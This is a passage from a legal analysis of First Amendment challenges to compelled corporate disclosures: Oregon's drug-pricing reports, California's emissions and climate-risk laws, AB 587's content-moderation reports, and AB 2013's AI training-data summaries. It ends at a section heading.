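Oregon first had to show a substantial interest. Koh accepted that consumers' curiosity would usually not be enough, but she thought Oregon had a more specific aim. Drug buyers know much less than drug makers, and the state wanted to narrow that gap so that buyers could bargain fairly. Oregon was also a large buyer itself. Its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion in 2022 on prescription drugs for people in its Medicaid and children's health programs, according to a brief that other states filed in its support.

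Whether HB 4005 directly advanced the state's aim depended largely on which aim the court considered. Mosman had asked for evidence that the law would make drugs cheaper. Koh replied that Oregon had never claimed it would. The state wanted to give buyers information and bargaining power, and she thought it was "common sense" that publishing information about prices and costs would do that. The D.C. Circuit had used similar reasoning to uphold the meat labels, but it was applying the lenient test, while Koh was applying *Central Hudson*.

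A coalition supporting the law did offer some evidence on prices from Vermont, which passed a similar law in 2016. Over the next four years, the number of drugs whose prices rose enough to require a report fell by 79 percent. Koh mentioned this in a footnote but did not rely on it. Companies may have raised prices less, or they may only have kept each increase just below the reporting threshold.

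At the last step of the test, PhRMA argued that the law covered too few companies because it left out others in the supply chain, such as pharmacy benefit managers, which manage drug coverage for insurers and employers. Koh answered with Justice White's point in *Zauderer* that governments may deal with a problem piece by piece. She added that this step guards against laws that restrict too much speech, not too little. She also cited *Riley* again, because Oregon published the information itself and did not interfere with the companies' own communications.

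### The argument about costs that PhRMA did not make

Koh concluded that every item on Oregon's list was constitutional, including manufacturing costs, marketing costs and safety research. The ruling is a weaker precedent for spending reports than it appears, because PhRMA hardly contested those items. In the trial court, the group attacked only the duty to explain price increases, and on appeal it did not name a single item that Oregon could have done without.

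A company that objected to the cost figures could have asked why buyers need to know what it spends on safety research, or whether one total would serve them as well as four separate amounts. It could also have argued that splitting costs among products takes so much judgment that the result is not really a fact. The word "direct" in the Oregon law reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If scientists run one safety study on two related drugs, the company still has to decide how to divide the cost.

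Koh quoted the rule that cases "are not precedential for propositions not considered" to limit one of the technology cases. A later challenger could try to use the same rule to limit her decision on costs, though probably not by much. She considered whether cost figures are commercial speech and decided that they are, but she had little reason to ask whether Oregon needed each figure.

### Judge Bea's dissent, item by item

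Bea considered the whole list because Mosman's judgment had struck down all of it. He thought some of the items were probably constitutional. He classed the rest as "pricing strategy" and would have applied strict scrutiny to them. Oregon did not claim that its law could pass that test, so he would have struck those items down.

| What the company must report | Bea's view | His reason |
|---|---|---|
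| Current price, latest increase, introductory price and five-year price history | Probably constitutional | Factual, uncontroversial marketing information |
| Time on the market, sales revenue and highest foreign prices | Probably constitutional | The same |
| Factors behind the increase, and anything else relevant | Unconstitutional | They reveal the company's opinions and reasons |
| Direct costs of manufacturing, marketing, distribution and safety research | Unconstitutional | Focusing on costs implies that only higher costs can justify a higher price |
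| Publicly funded research and development costs | Unconstitutional | The same |
| Profit from the drug | Unconstitutional | No separate reason |
| Generic versions | Unconstitutional | Sellers do not usually tell buyers about cheaper rivals |
| Supporting documents | Listed with the disputed items | No separate reason |

Most of his argument concerned the explanations. He wrote that a person buying a Ford pickup does not expect the dealer to reveal Ford's tariff forecasts or its view of its competitors. If a drug maker kept an increase small because it feared public anger, a full account of its reasons would include its views on whether that anger was fair. He rejected Oregon's assurance that a short list would do, because its lawyer had said so only on the condition that the list really explained the increase. If a company raised its price because it expected tariffs on its rivals' drugs,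 it would have to report that. He also did not accept that drug prices are less political than the subjects of the technology cases, citing a September 2024 poll in which 47 percent of respondents called reducing drug costs the most important issue for their vote or one of the most important.

These objections are much weaker for direct costs. A company that reports spending $4 million on safety research for a drug has not revealed a forecast or a fear. Bea had two arguments that covered such figures anyway. One relied on his definition of commercial speech, which includes only the kind of thing people would disclose when proposing a sale. Sellers seldom disclose their costs, so cost figures do not qualify, however factual they are. On this view, strict scrutiny could apply to almost any required spending report, because such reports are meant to reveal what companies would not volunteer.

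The other was the message he saw in Oregon's choice of questions. By asking mainly about costs, he wrote, the state implied that only rising costs could justify a price increase, when a company might have good reasons related to demand or competition. Koh compared the list to a nutrition label. Shoppers know that the government chose to ask about sugar and fat, so they do not take the choice as the cereal maker's opinion. Bea answered that if this were enough, the government could compel any message and claim that everyone knew it came from the government.

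That objection is fair against a slogan or the conflict minerals label, but less persuasive against a dollar amount. The company supplies the number, which means the same thing whether or not the reader accepts the state's reason for asking. Some of Bea's distinctions are also hard to explain. He accepted reporting a drug's revenue but not its profit, and gave no reason for the difference.

He would have sent the case back for Mosman to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without the disputed parts. Koh wrote that if any items had been unconstitutional, the right course would have been to strike only those.

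### Trade secrets and the Fifth Amendment

Even if companies lose a free speech challenge to a law requiring spending reports, they can challenge it under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. Oregon law treats trade secrets as property. Under HB 4005, trade secrets include production data and other valuable information that only certain people in a company know and that gives the company an advantage over competitors.

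A company can mark any part of its report as a trade secret, and the department must then keep that part off its website unless "the public interest" requires disclosure. By May 2020, companies had made 4,865 secrecy claims in 1,112 reports. PhRMA, citing one of the department's annual reports, put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. When the Ninth Circuit ruled, the department had never published anything a company had claimed as a trade secret.

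That record shows restraint by the department, but perhaps only while the lawsuit lasted. When Mosman asked whether the case had influenced the department's decisions, Oregon's lawyer said it was "possible". The record also means the public has seen less than the list of requirements suggests. A state can win the right to demand cost figures and still publish few of them if companies claim secrecy freely and the agency never overrules them.

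PhRMA argued that every use of the public interest exception would be a taking, because a secret loses its value once everyone knows it. Mosman agreed, but all three appeals judges rejected the argument. The government had not physically seized anything, so Koh applied the *Penn Central* test, from a 1978 Supreme Court case. Under that test, courts consider the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, the economic harm, and the character of the government's action.

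She relied most on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about safety data that a pesticide maker gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. The law on secrecy had changed twice, and the outcome depended on when the company submitted the data.

1. Before 1972 the law did not mention secrecy. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so disclosure was not a taking.
2. From 1972 to 1978 the law promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Publishing that data could be a taking.
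3. After 1978 the law allowed the agency to publish health, safety and environmental data even if it was secret. A company that submitted data anyway had accepted the risk.

Koh thought HB 4005 matched the third period, because it warns companies in advance that the state may publish their secrets. PhRMA objected that drug makers get nothing in return except permission to sell a legal product. This objection had some support from a 2015 case, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as fair payment for 47 percent of a farmer's crop. Koh found drugs more like pesticides than raisins, because drugs and pesticides are both potentially dangerous and sold in heavily regulated markets. An industry with a shorter history of regulation could more easily claim that it expected its secrets to stay secret.

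PhRMA also hurt its case by bringing a facial challenge, which required it to show that no disclosure under the exception could ever be lawful. Koh could imagine the department publishing part of a large collection of data and leaving most of its value intact. Bea agreed that the facial claim failed, because Oregon's trade secret law had long contained a similar exception and companies could not reasonably have expected complete protection. Neither opinion prevents a company from suing if Oregon publishes one of its trade secrets.

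### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2025, and on February 20, 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to take it. The case is now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* because Sean O'Day became director of the Oregon department.

According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026), the petition's first question is whether a reporting requirement is subject to intermediate scrutiny, and survives it, "so long as it aims to correct 'information asymmetries' that are 'product-specific'". The second is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect their trade secrets to remain secret. The first question is much broader than PhRMA's argument in the trial court. An answer could cover cost figures as well as explanations, even though the lower courts hardly discussed the costs.

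Oregon at first waived its right to respond. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026) shows that the AI developer xAI filed a brief on March 26 and that the Court asked Oregon for a response four days later. xAI had its own interest in the case because it was challenging California's law on AI training data, the subject of the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

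xAI supported the drug makers in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). According to Morgan (2026), in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, xAI mainly warned that Oregon's theory would let a state demand any information it thought consumers might find interesting. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which also wants the Court to reverse. The warning overstates what Koh held, because she required more than consumer curiosity and stressed how closely the reports were tied to the sale of particular drugs. But it does identify a weak point. Sellers know more than buyers in nearly every market, so a state could claim an information asymmetry almost anywhere.

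The Oregon Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) called the decision a routine application of settled law to an unusual market. It said PhRMA had cited no appeals decision that refused to treat required disclosures about the sale of commercial products as commercial speech. It also said the Ninth Circuit had upheld the law because of evidence linking transparency laws to smaller price increases. The last claim makes the ruling sound more demanding than it was, because Koh mentioned the evidence from Vermont only after explaining that lower prices were not the law's stated goal.

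Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that on June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case. The Court makes this request in only about a dozen cases a term, and Morgan took it as a sign of interest. The request neither commits the Court to hearing the case nor suspends the Ninth Circuit's ruling. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, lists the petition as pending. Unless the justices take the case and reverse, the ruling remains binding on federal trial courts in nine western states, including California.

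## Greenhouse gas emissions and climate risk: California's two laws

On October 7, 2023, five months before the SEC adopted its climate rule, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first state laws requiring large companies to publish much of the same information. Business groups challenged the two laws, and their case produced a First Amendment ruling, which the SEC case never did. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report their own emissions while the lawsuit continues, but blocked it from requiring them to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own financial risks from climate change.

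### Three scopes of emissions and a report on risk

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, requires American companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, requires such companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on how climate change could hurt them financially and what they are doing about it. Both laws cover private and publicly traded companies.

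The Ninth Circuit estimated that 1,971 companies fall under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amended Complaint*, the business groups had put the total at more than 10,000.

SB 253 sorts emissions into three scopes, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) defines as follows:

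- **Scope 1** covers sources that the company directly owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks.
- **Scope 2** covers the production of electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and uses.
- **Scope 3** covers all other indirect emissions from sources the company does not own or directly control. They can come before its own work, as when a supplier makes parts, or after it, as when a customer uses the product.

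Consider an imaginary maker of frozen pizza. The figures below are invented, but they show why the three scopes raise different problems.

| Source of emissions | Scope | How the company gets the figure | Metric tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burned in its ovens | 1 | From its gas bills | 20,000 |
| Electricity for its freezers | 2 | 50 million kilowatt-hours on its electricity bills, at 0.4 kilograms each | 20,000 |
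| Making the 50,000 tons of cheese it buys | 3 | From industry averages of 8 to 10 tons of emissions per ton of cheese | 400,000 to 500,000 |

The cheese accounts for most of the company's total emissions, but the company knows less about that figure than any other. The gap between the high and low estimates is more than twice the company's Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions combined. Other companies will also report some of the same emissions. A ton of greenhouse gas from the dairy's boiler counts as Scope 1 for the dairy and Scope 3 for both the pizza maker and the supermarket.

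SB 253 requires companies to calculate Scope 3 emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting standards, and to have an outside party check their reports (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal*). The law also protects companies from penalties for Scope 3 errors made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, which suggests that legislators expected those figures to be rough.

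California was slow to implement SB 253. The law gave the California Air Resources Board until January 2025 to adopt regulations, and the legislature later gave it six more months. The board was still revising its proposed regulation in late July 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). The board also moved the deadline for the first Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports from June 30 to August 10, 2026, and then to November 10. Scope 3 reports were to begin in 2027.

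### The case before the ruling

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued in their complaint that the laws forced companies into controversial speech "untethered to any commercial purpose or transaction", and that the state wanted to use political and economic pressure to change companies' behavior. They also quoted what Newsom wrote when he signed SB 253, that its deadlines were "likely infeasible" and that companies might report inconsistent information. The plaintiffs also claimed that the laws conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce, but the appeal concerned only speech.

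Judge Otis Wright, of the federal district court in Los Angeles, refused to block either law on August 13, 2025. He found that both regulated commercial speech. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to SB 253 because he considered emissions figures purely factual and uncontroversial. He applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 261 because a report on climate risk includes a company's opinions, and he found that the law would probably pass.

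The business groups appealed and asked the Ninth Circuit to block both laws during the appeal. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), they argued that investors' "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech, that no evidence showed the laws would meaningfully reduce emissions, and that the state had not proved that companies were widely deceiving the public.

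The groups challenging the laws wanted a quick ruling because the first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026. When the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by November 3, 2025, they filed an emergency request with the Supreme Court, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). On November 18, the Ninth Circuit paused SB 261 but not SB 253. The groups then withdrew their Supreme Court request, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025).

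The Ninth Circuit did not explain why it treated the two laws differently. Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* noted that the order protected only members of the groups that had sued, though the U.S. Chamber and the California Chamber are both large organizations.

Three judges heard the appeal on January 9, 2026. They concentrated on whether the reports were commercial speech, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*. Akin Gump's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261* reported that the judges also kept returning to the burden of Scope 3 reporting. They ruled ten months later, the day before the first SB 253 reports were due.

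### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge visiting from Brooklyn. Nguyen held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that "bear on capital transactions", meaning decisions to invest in a company or lend to it. She wrote that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because higher emissions may mean a greater risk of poor returns (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). For example, if the government taxed carbon at $50 a ton, the pizza maker's gas ovens would cost it an extra $1 million a year, which a lender might want to know.

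This goes further than *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, the Oregon drug pricing case, where the Ninth Circuit tied each report to the sale of a particular drug. SB 253 is not tied to any particular loan or sale of shares, and even a private company with no plans to raise money must report. The business groups argued that California should have limited the law to public companies, but Nguyen rejected the argument. One reason to agree with her is that private companies also borrow money and sell stakes, and people who deal with them usually have much less published information than stock market investors do.

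Nguyen also distinguished SB 253 from recent cases in which courts had applied strict scrutiny. She wrote that the law does not make a company "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions", or endorse California's climate policies. Unlike the conflict minerals label, an emissions figure in tons is not an admission of guilt, although a reader may well blame the company after seeing it.

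She then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. She accepted two of the three interests California offered.

Nguyen held that the state had a substantial interest in reducing information asymmetry, because investors need accurate emissions data and companies have it. This answered the "curiosity" objection, at least for emissions that might affect an investor's returns. She held that reducing emissions was also a substantial interest, and she credited California's evidence from studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent where companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2.

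That evidence mattered because the SEC had none like it in the conflict minerals case, while California could point to measured results from the same kind of requirement. Emissions may not fall by as much in California as they did in the studies, since companies that already publish their emissions would have less reason to change. But intermediate scrutiny does not require the state to predict the exact size of the benefit.

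Nguyen rejected the third interest, preventing misleading speech. California said that some companies misled consumers by advertising themselves as environmentally responsible or publicizing climate commitments. Morrison Foerster reports that she found no proof that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people. Some of the conduct the state complained of, such as using green branding while lobbying against climate laws, was not inherently misleading either. Ohio had won *Zauderer* on the same interest without a survey, but that case concerned a fact missing from a specific advertisement. California was making a claim about how companies generally behave.

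The business groups also proposed that California estimate companies' emissions itself. Nguyen did not accept this as a reason to block the law. The state does not have a pizza maker's gas bills, for example, so its estimate would be less accurate than the company's own figure.

### What suppliers and customers emit

Nguyen reached the opposite result on Scope 3. She wrote that these reports concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and that they were too weakly connected to the company's own operations and to investment in it to count as commercial speech. She therefore applied strict scrutiny. She assumed that California's interests were compelling but found that the requirement was not narrowly tailored.

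Her main objection to the investor rationale for Scope 3 reporting was the accuracy of the figures. Third parties hold the data, so a company would have to collect it from suppliers, contractors and others, or rely on estimates such as industry averages. She thought neither method would be accurate enough to justify the requirement when California could encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. She also thought that emissions so far removed from the company had too little effect on its risks or profits for investors to need the figures. The state had submitted no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and the studies that supported its case on Scopes 1 and 2 did not cover Scope 3.

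State-produced estimates were thus an inadequate substitute for Scopes 1 and 2 but an adequate one for Scope 3, partly because the two tests differ and partly because of who has the information. If the pizza maker would only multiply its cheese purchases by an industry average, California could do roughly the same calculation. The weakness in this argument is that the state would have to get the purchase figures from the company.

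The line between a company's own operations and other people's conduct is also less clear than the opinion suggests. Scope 2 emissions come from a power station that someone else owns. The pizza maker can read its electricity meter, but it must rely on an average for how much carbon each kilowatt-hour produced. Nguyen's distinction therefore works better as a matter of degree, since it can't rest on ownership alone or on whether a figure involves estimation. For Scope 2, a company controls how much power it uses, has a bill that proves it, and needs only one outside number to finish the calculation, while Scope 3 may involve thousands of suppliers and millions of customers.

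Nguyen's argument that Scope 3 matters little to investors is weakest for oil companies. An oil company's Scope 3 emissions include those from motorists burning its gasoline, and the company would lose sales if a new law pushed those motorists toward electric cars. An investor could reasonably care more about that risk than about the fuel burned at the company's own refineries. So if a narrower law required companies to disclose only the emissions from the use of their main product, those disclosures might be more likely to count as commercial speech, though Nguyen's opinion does not guarantee this.

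The holding could also affect laws unrelated to climate. The unchallenged part of the conflict minerals rule makes companies report on smelters and mines they do not own. A company that wanted to attack it now could cite *Sanchez*. The government would answer that the minerals end up in the company's product, so the report describes the product, just as a cow's birthplace on a meat label describes the steak in the package. It would argue that this link is closer than the one between a company and a customer's drive to the shop.

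### Predictions about climate risk

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional. Stempel (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that the panel objected to making companies share "value-laden" judgments on a "politically fraught" subject instead of facts.

An SB 261 report, unlike an emissions report, would have required a company to predict uncertain events, including new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The company would also have had to assess how climate change should influence its business model and strategy. Nguyen called this a "speculative and contested policy question" and wrote that the law compelled "subjective ideological assessments". She therefore treated the reports as noncommercial speech, as the Ninth Circuit had treated reports on content moderation in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

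Under SB 253, the pizza maker would have to report how much gas its ovens burned last year. To comply with SB 261, it might have to say whether it expects a tax on methane from cows, whether shoppers will turn against cheese, and whether it should start selling vegan pizza. Two honest managers with the same data could disagree about all three of those questions, but they would give nearly the same figure for gas use.

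SB 261 failed strict scrutiny. The court held that California could have informed investors through less restrictive measures, such as incentives for companies to report voluntarily. The state also failed to show that the reports would reduce emissions, which it could have regulated directly. A limit on emissions could cost a company far more than a report every two years, but it is less restrictive under this First Amendment test because it does not compel speech. The same reasoning could defeat almost any noncommercial disclosure mandate meant to change companies' behavior, because a legislature can usually regulate the behavior instead.

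The ruling is harder to reconcile with the political forecasts that public companies already publish in their annual reports. If every such forecast were an ideological assessment, those reports would be open to challenge too. Nguyen's reasoning allows a distinction, because she thought SB 261 went beyond economic information tied to a transaction. A risk described in an annual report helps people decide whether to buy that company's securities, and anyone selling securities chose to enter that market. SB 261 applied to any company with enough revenue, whether or not it sold securities.

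That distinction would be more convincing if Nguyen had not relied on investors' interests to uphold Scopes 1 and 2, which also apply to private companies. A better explanation is that SB 261 failed because it combined an uncertain link to any transaction with predictions and value judgments, within a framework the state had prescribed. On this reading, neither private ownership nor the subject of climate change was fatal by itself.

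In the buyback and drug pricing cases, the courts treated a company's reasons for a past decision as facts about the company. A company's forecast of what Congress will do in 2035 may be sincere, but nobody can check yet whether it is right. A legislature that wants to require explanations is therefore safer asking why a company did something than asking what it expects to happen.

An SB 261 report would probably include some plain facts, such as what a wildfire cost the company last year. The court still found the whole law likely unconstitutional, although it had analyzed SB 253 scope by scope. It may have treated the laws differently because SB 253 requires three separate figures, while SB 261 requires a single report that uses facts to support an overall assessment.

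### Judge Bennett's vote and the objections from both sides

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws. He concurred in the judgment against Scope 3 reporting and SB 261, but dissented from the decision to let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting go ahead. Those were the only requirements that survived, and the judges split two to one on them.

The strongest argument for blocking those requirements too is that Nguyen's idea of commercial speech has no obvious limit. Almost anything about a company might affect its profits and so "bear on capital transactions". Staff turnover and union relations do, and perhaps its directors' political donations do too. If a possible effect on returns were enough to make a report commercial speech, a legislature would only have to pass a fairly easy test to require disclosure of all of this. It could also require disclosure of directors' political ideologies,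 which had worried Judge Randolph in the conflict minerals case.

Nguyen partly addresses this by also requiring that the information be factual and concern the company's own operations, and that the company not have to accept blame or endorse a policy. Those conditions would exclude a director's private opinions, but not staff turnover. Whether that is a flaw depends on one's view of mandatory reporting. A court that accepts the long-standing requirements to report revenue, debt and executive pay may see little harm in requiring another figure.

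The business groups also objected to the state's motives. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complaint, they argued that California was using speech to change conduct it had chosen not to regulate. The studies that Nguyen credited partly support this, since they show that companies emit less once they have to report. She counted that effect in the law's favor, while a challenger would see it as evidence that the state was recruiting companies to build public pressure against themselves. But many accepted disclosures work the same way. For example, a restaurant that must post calorie counts may make its burgers smaller, and few people would say this harms the restaurant's freedom of speech.

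Supporters of the laws object that the court left out most of the emissions. SEJ's *Corporations Win “Free Speech” Right To Hide Pollution* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of an article from the news site The Lever, says the Scope 3 requirement covered "the bulk" of companies' climate-affecting emissions. For fossil fuel companies, these include emissions from coal plants and cars. A report limited to Scopes 1 and 2 can also mislead. If the pizza maker hired another firm to run its delivery trucks, their emissions would move from Scope 1 to Scope 3 and disappear from its report, even though the trucks would burn as much fuel as before.

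This is a serious objection to the result as climate policy, but it only partly answers the legal reasoning, because a large total does not make the individual figures accurate. The state would need to show that rough Scope 3 estimates still help investors. It might argue that even a wide range can distinguish a company whose suppliers emit a lot from one whose suppliers emit very little. In the pizza maker's case, a lender could see from even the lowest estimate that a tax on dairy emissions threatens the company more than a tax on gas.

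Stempel reported that Daryl Joseffer, who heads the U.S. Chamber's litigation arm, called the decision an "important victory" that stopped the "most onerous" requirements. Joseffer said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions. Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors and companies on sustainability, reaffirmed its support for the laws on the day of the ruling.

### Severability, rehearing and the merits

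The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Wright, who must decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without it. If it can't, WilmerHale warns, he could block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and Scope 2 requirements that the appeals court found likely constitutional.

California courts generally ask whether the invalid part of a law can be removed cleanly from the text, whether the rest still works, and whether the legislature would have passed the rest on its own. The state should do well on the first two questions because Scope 3 reporting has its own starting year and was not part of the first round of reports. The business groups have a stronger case on the third. They can argue that legislators wanted a full account of corporate emissions and would not have passed a law that left out the largest part. The state can reply that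 legislators phased in the requirements, so they must have thought Scope 1 and 2 reporting was worth having even without Scope 3.

Either side could also ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale calculated that a petition was generally due around November 23, 2026, and an update from The Dispute Index that day still described rehearing as a possibility. Both sides have a reason to try, since the business groups lost on Scopes 1 and 2 and the state lost on everything else. But a majority of the court's active judges would have to agree, and either side could end up worse off.

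The Supreme Court could also review this case, and it could change the governing law before then. In their pending *Stolfi* petition, the drug makers ask whether correcting an information asymmetry is enough to justify a reporting requirement. Nguyen accepted that interest as substantial when she upheld the Scope 1 and 2 requirements. A broad ruling for the drug makers would weaken that part of her opinion, although the separate interest in reducing emissions, with its 7 to 8 percent figure, might still support the law.

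The ruling covered only a preliminary injunction, so both sides can still present more evidence to Wright. California could look for studies of how Scope 3 reporting affects emissions, or for surveys showing that green advertising misleads consumers. New evidence would help more with the rejected claim about misleading speech than with Scope 3 and SB 261. The judges classed those two requirements as noncommercial speech because of what companies would have to say, and a study of the requirements' effects would not change that.

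Morrison Foerster expects that California's legislature may propose similar legislation in 2027. A new bill could require companies to report facts they already know instead of predictions, such as what fires and floods cost them last year, how much they paid for insurance, and how much fuel they sold.

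## Reports required of technology companies: content moderation and AI training data

For now, California can require a company to report its own emissions but not its views on how climate change might hurt it. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in a 2024 case about social media. The main question in xAI's challenge to California's training data law is how that distinction applies to AI developers. The Ninth Circuit heard the challenge on November 18, 2026, nine days after its climate ruling.

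### What AB 587 made platforms report

California's AB 587, passed in September 2022, required social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue to post their terms of service. Twice a year, they had to send the state attorney general a report on content moderation, which is how they decide which posts to remove or show to fewer people. A company that left out or misstated important information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

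The dispute was mainly about six categories of content:

- racism or hate speech;
- harassment;
- radicalization or extremism;
- misinformation or disinformation;
- political interference from abroad;
- distribution of controlled substances, which the legislature added later.

A company had to state whether its terms of service defined each category and, if so, give the definition and describe its policies. It also had to report how many items it had flagged in each category, how many it had acted on, how many views they received, and how often users appealed and won. No company had to adopt a category, so a platform with no rule on misinformation could report that it had none.

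X Corp., which owns the platform X (formerly Twitter), sued in September 2023. Judge William Shubb refused to block the law. He acknowledged that the reports did "not so easily fit the traditional definition of commercial speech", but he applied the *Zauderer* test because two appeals courts had applied it to platforms' disclosures. The Ninth Circuit reversed him in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous panel that included Judge Bennett, who later voted to block both of California's climate laws.

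### Why the category reports were noncommercial

Smith first applied the usual definitions of commercial speech and found that the reports did not propose a transaction, were not advertisements, and were not something companies had an economic motive to write. The Ninth Circuit had sometimes extended the category to speech such as contract negotiations and product warnings, because they communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. Smith thought the reports went beyond communicating such terms. A platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, he wrote, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies" are different.

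Smith gave examples of the judgments a company would have to reveal, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation, or whether a post repeating rhetoric from campus protests is hate speech. A company that answers either question takes a side in a political argument. He expected companies to face a backlash whatever they reported, since even a company that defined none of the categories would be criticized for moderating too little.

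California replied that AB 587 was only a transparency measure. Smith asked, "Transparency into what?" He also rejected the idea that speech is commercial whenever it might affect a customer's choice of platform. Under that test, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations and defend the law under a lenient standard.

The ruling blocked the requirements to report both definitions and statistics. A platform's total number of removed posts is an ordinary count, but the number it removed as "extremism" depends on what the platform considers extreme, so reporting that number also discloses the company's opinion. Smith distinguished AB 587 from the Texas and Florida laws in the cases Shubb had followed because those laws required disclosures about moderation in general, without naming controversial subjects. He left open whether California could require the less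 contentious parts of the report, such as a description of how automated moderation works.

In another case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court treated those reports as noncommercial speech too, because companies had to "opine on and mitigate the risk" that children would see harmful content. The topic was less divisive than hate speech, since few people favor exposing children to harmful content, but the requirement was still a problem because companies had to decide which content was harmful.

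### How AB 587 failed strict scrutiny

Smith applied strict scrutiny because he had found the reports noncommercial and California did not dispute that AB 587 was content-based. The state also did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny. Smith held that the category provisions were probably unconstitutional because California could have informed consumers while compelling less speech. For example, it could have required a company to disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of speech without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals.

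These alternatives are not obviously better. A company reporting that it moderates "hate speech" is still using the state's category, and readers might not be able to tell what the rule is from a sample without explanations. Smith wrote in a footnote that he was not saying either alternative would be constitutional. He had little reason to examine them closely, since California had not defended the law under strict scrutiny.

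The panel sent the case back for Shubb to block the category provisions and decide whether the rest of AB 587 could stand without them. It allowed a facial challenge because the provisions raised the same First Amendment problem for every company they covered.

### The twelve topics in a training data summary

In September 2024, the month of the *X Corp.* decision, California enacted AB 2013, a law on the data that developers use to train generative AI. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its system's training data on its own website. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers both free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022.

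The summary must cover twelve topics. The answers below are invented, for an imaginary developer of a medical chatbot.

| Topic | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public web pages and a publisher's medical journals |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | The journals help it answer medical questions |
| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | 1 to 5 billion documents |
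| 4. Types of data points | Articles, forum posts and labeled X-rays |
| 5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain | It includes copyrighted articles |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | It licensed the journals but not the web pages |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Yes, some web pages name people |
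| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | No |
| 9. Any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removed duplicates and spam to improve accuracy |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | 2019 to 2025, and continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | March 2025 |
| 12. Whether development used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated | Yes, for practice conversations |

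Most of these answers are plain facts about how the developer made its product. Topics 2 and 9 also cover purposes, and xAI has concentrated on those two topics.

AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defense systems that only federal bodies can use. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law does not exempt small developers. It also sets no penalty of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

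The law also does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, and developers have published very general ones. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups its data by broad source, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. xAI has posted a similarly broad summary, even while arguing that California can't require one.

### Why Judge Bernal called the summaries commercial speech

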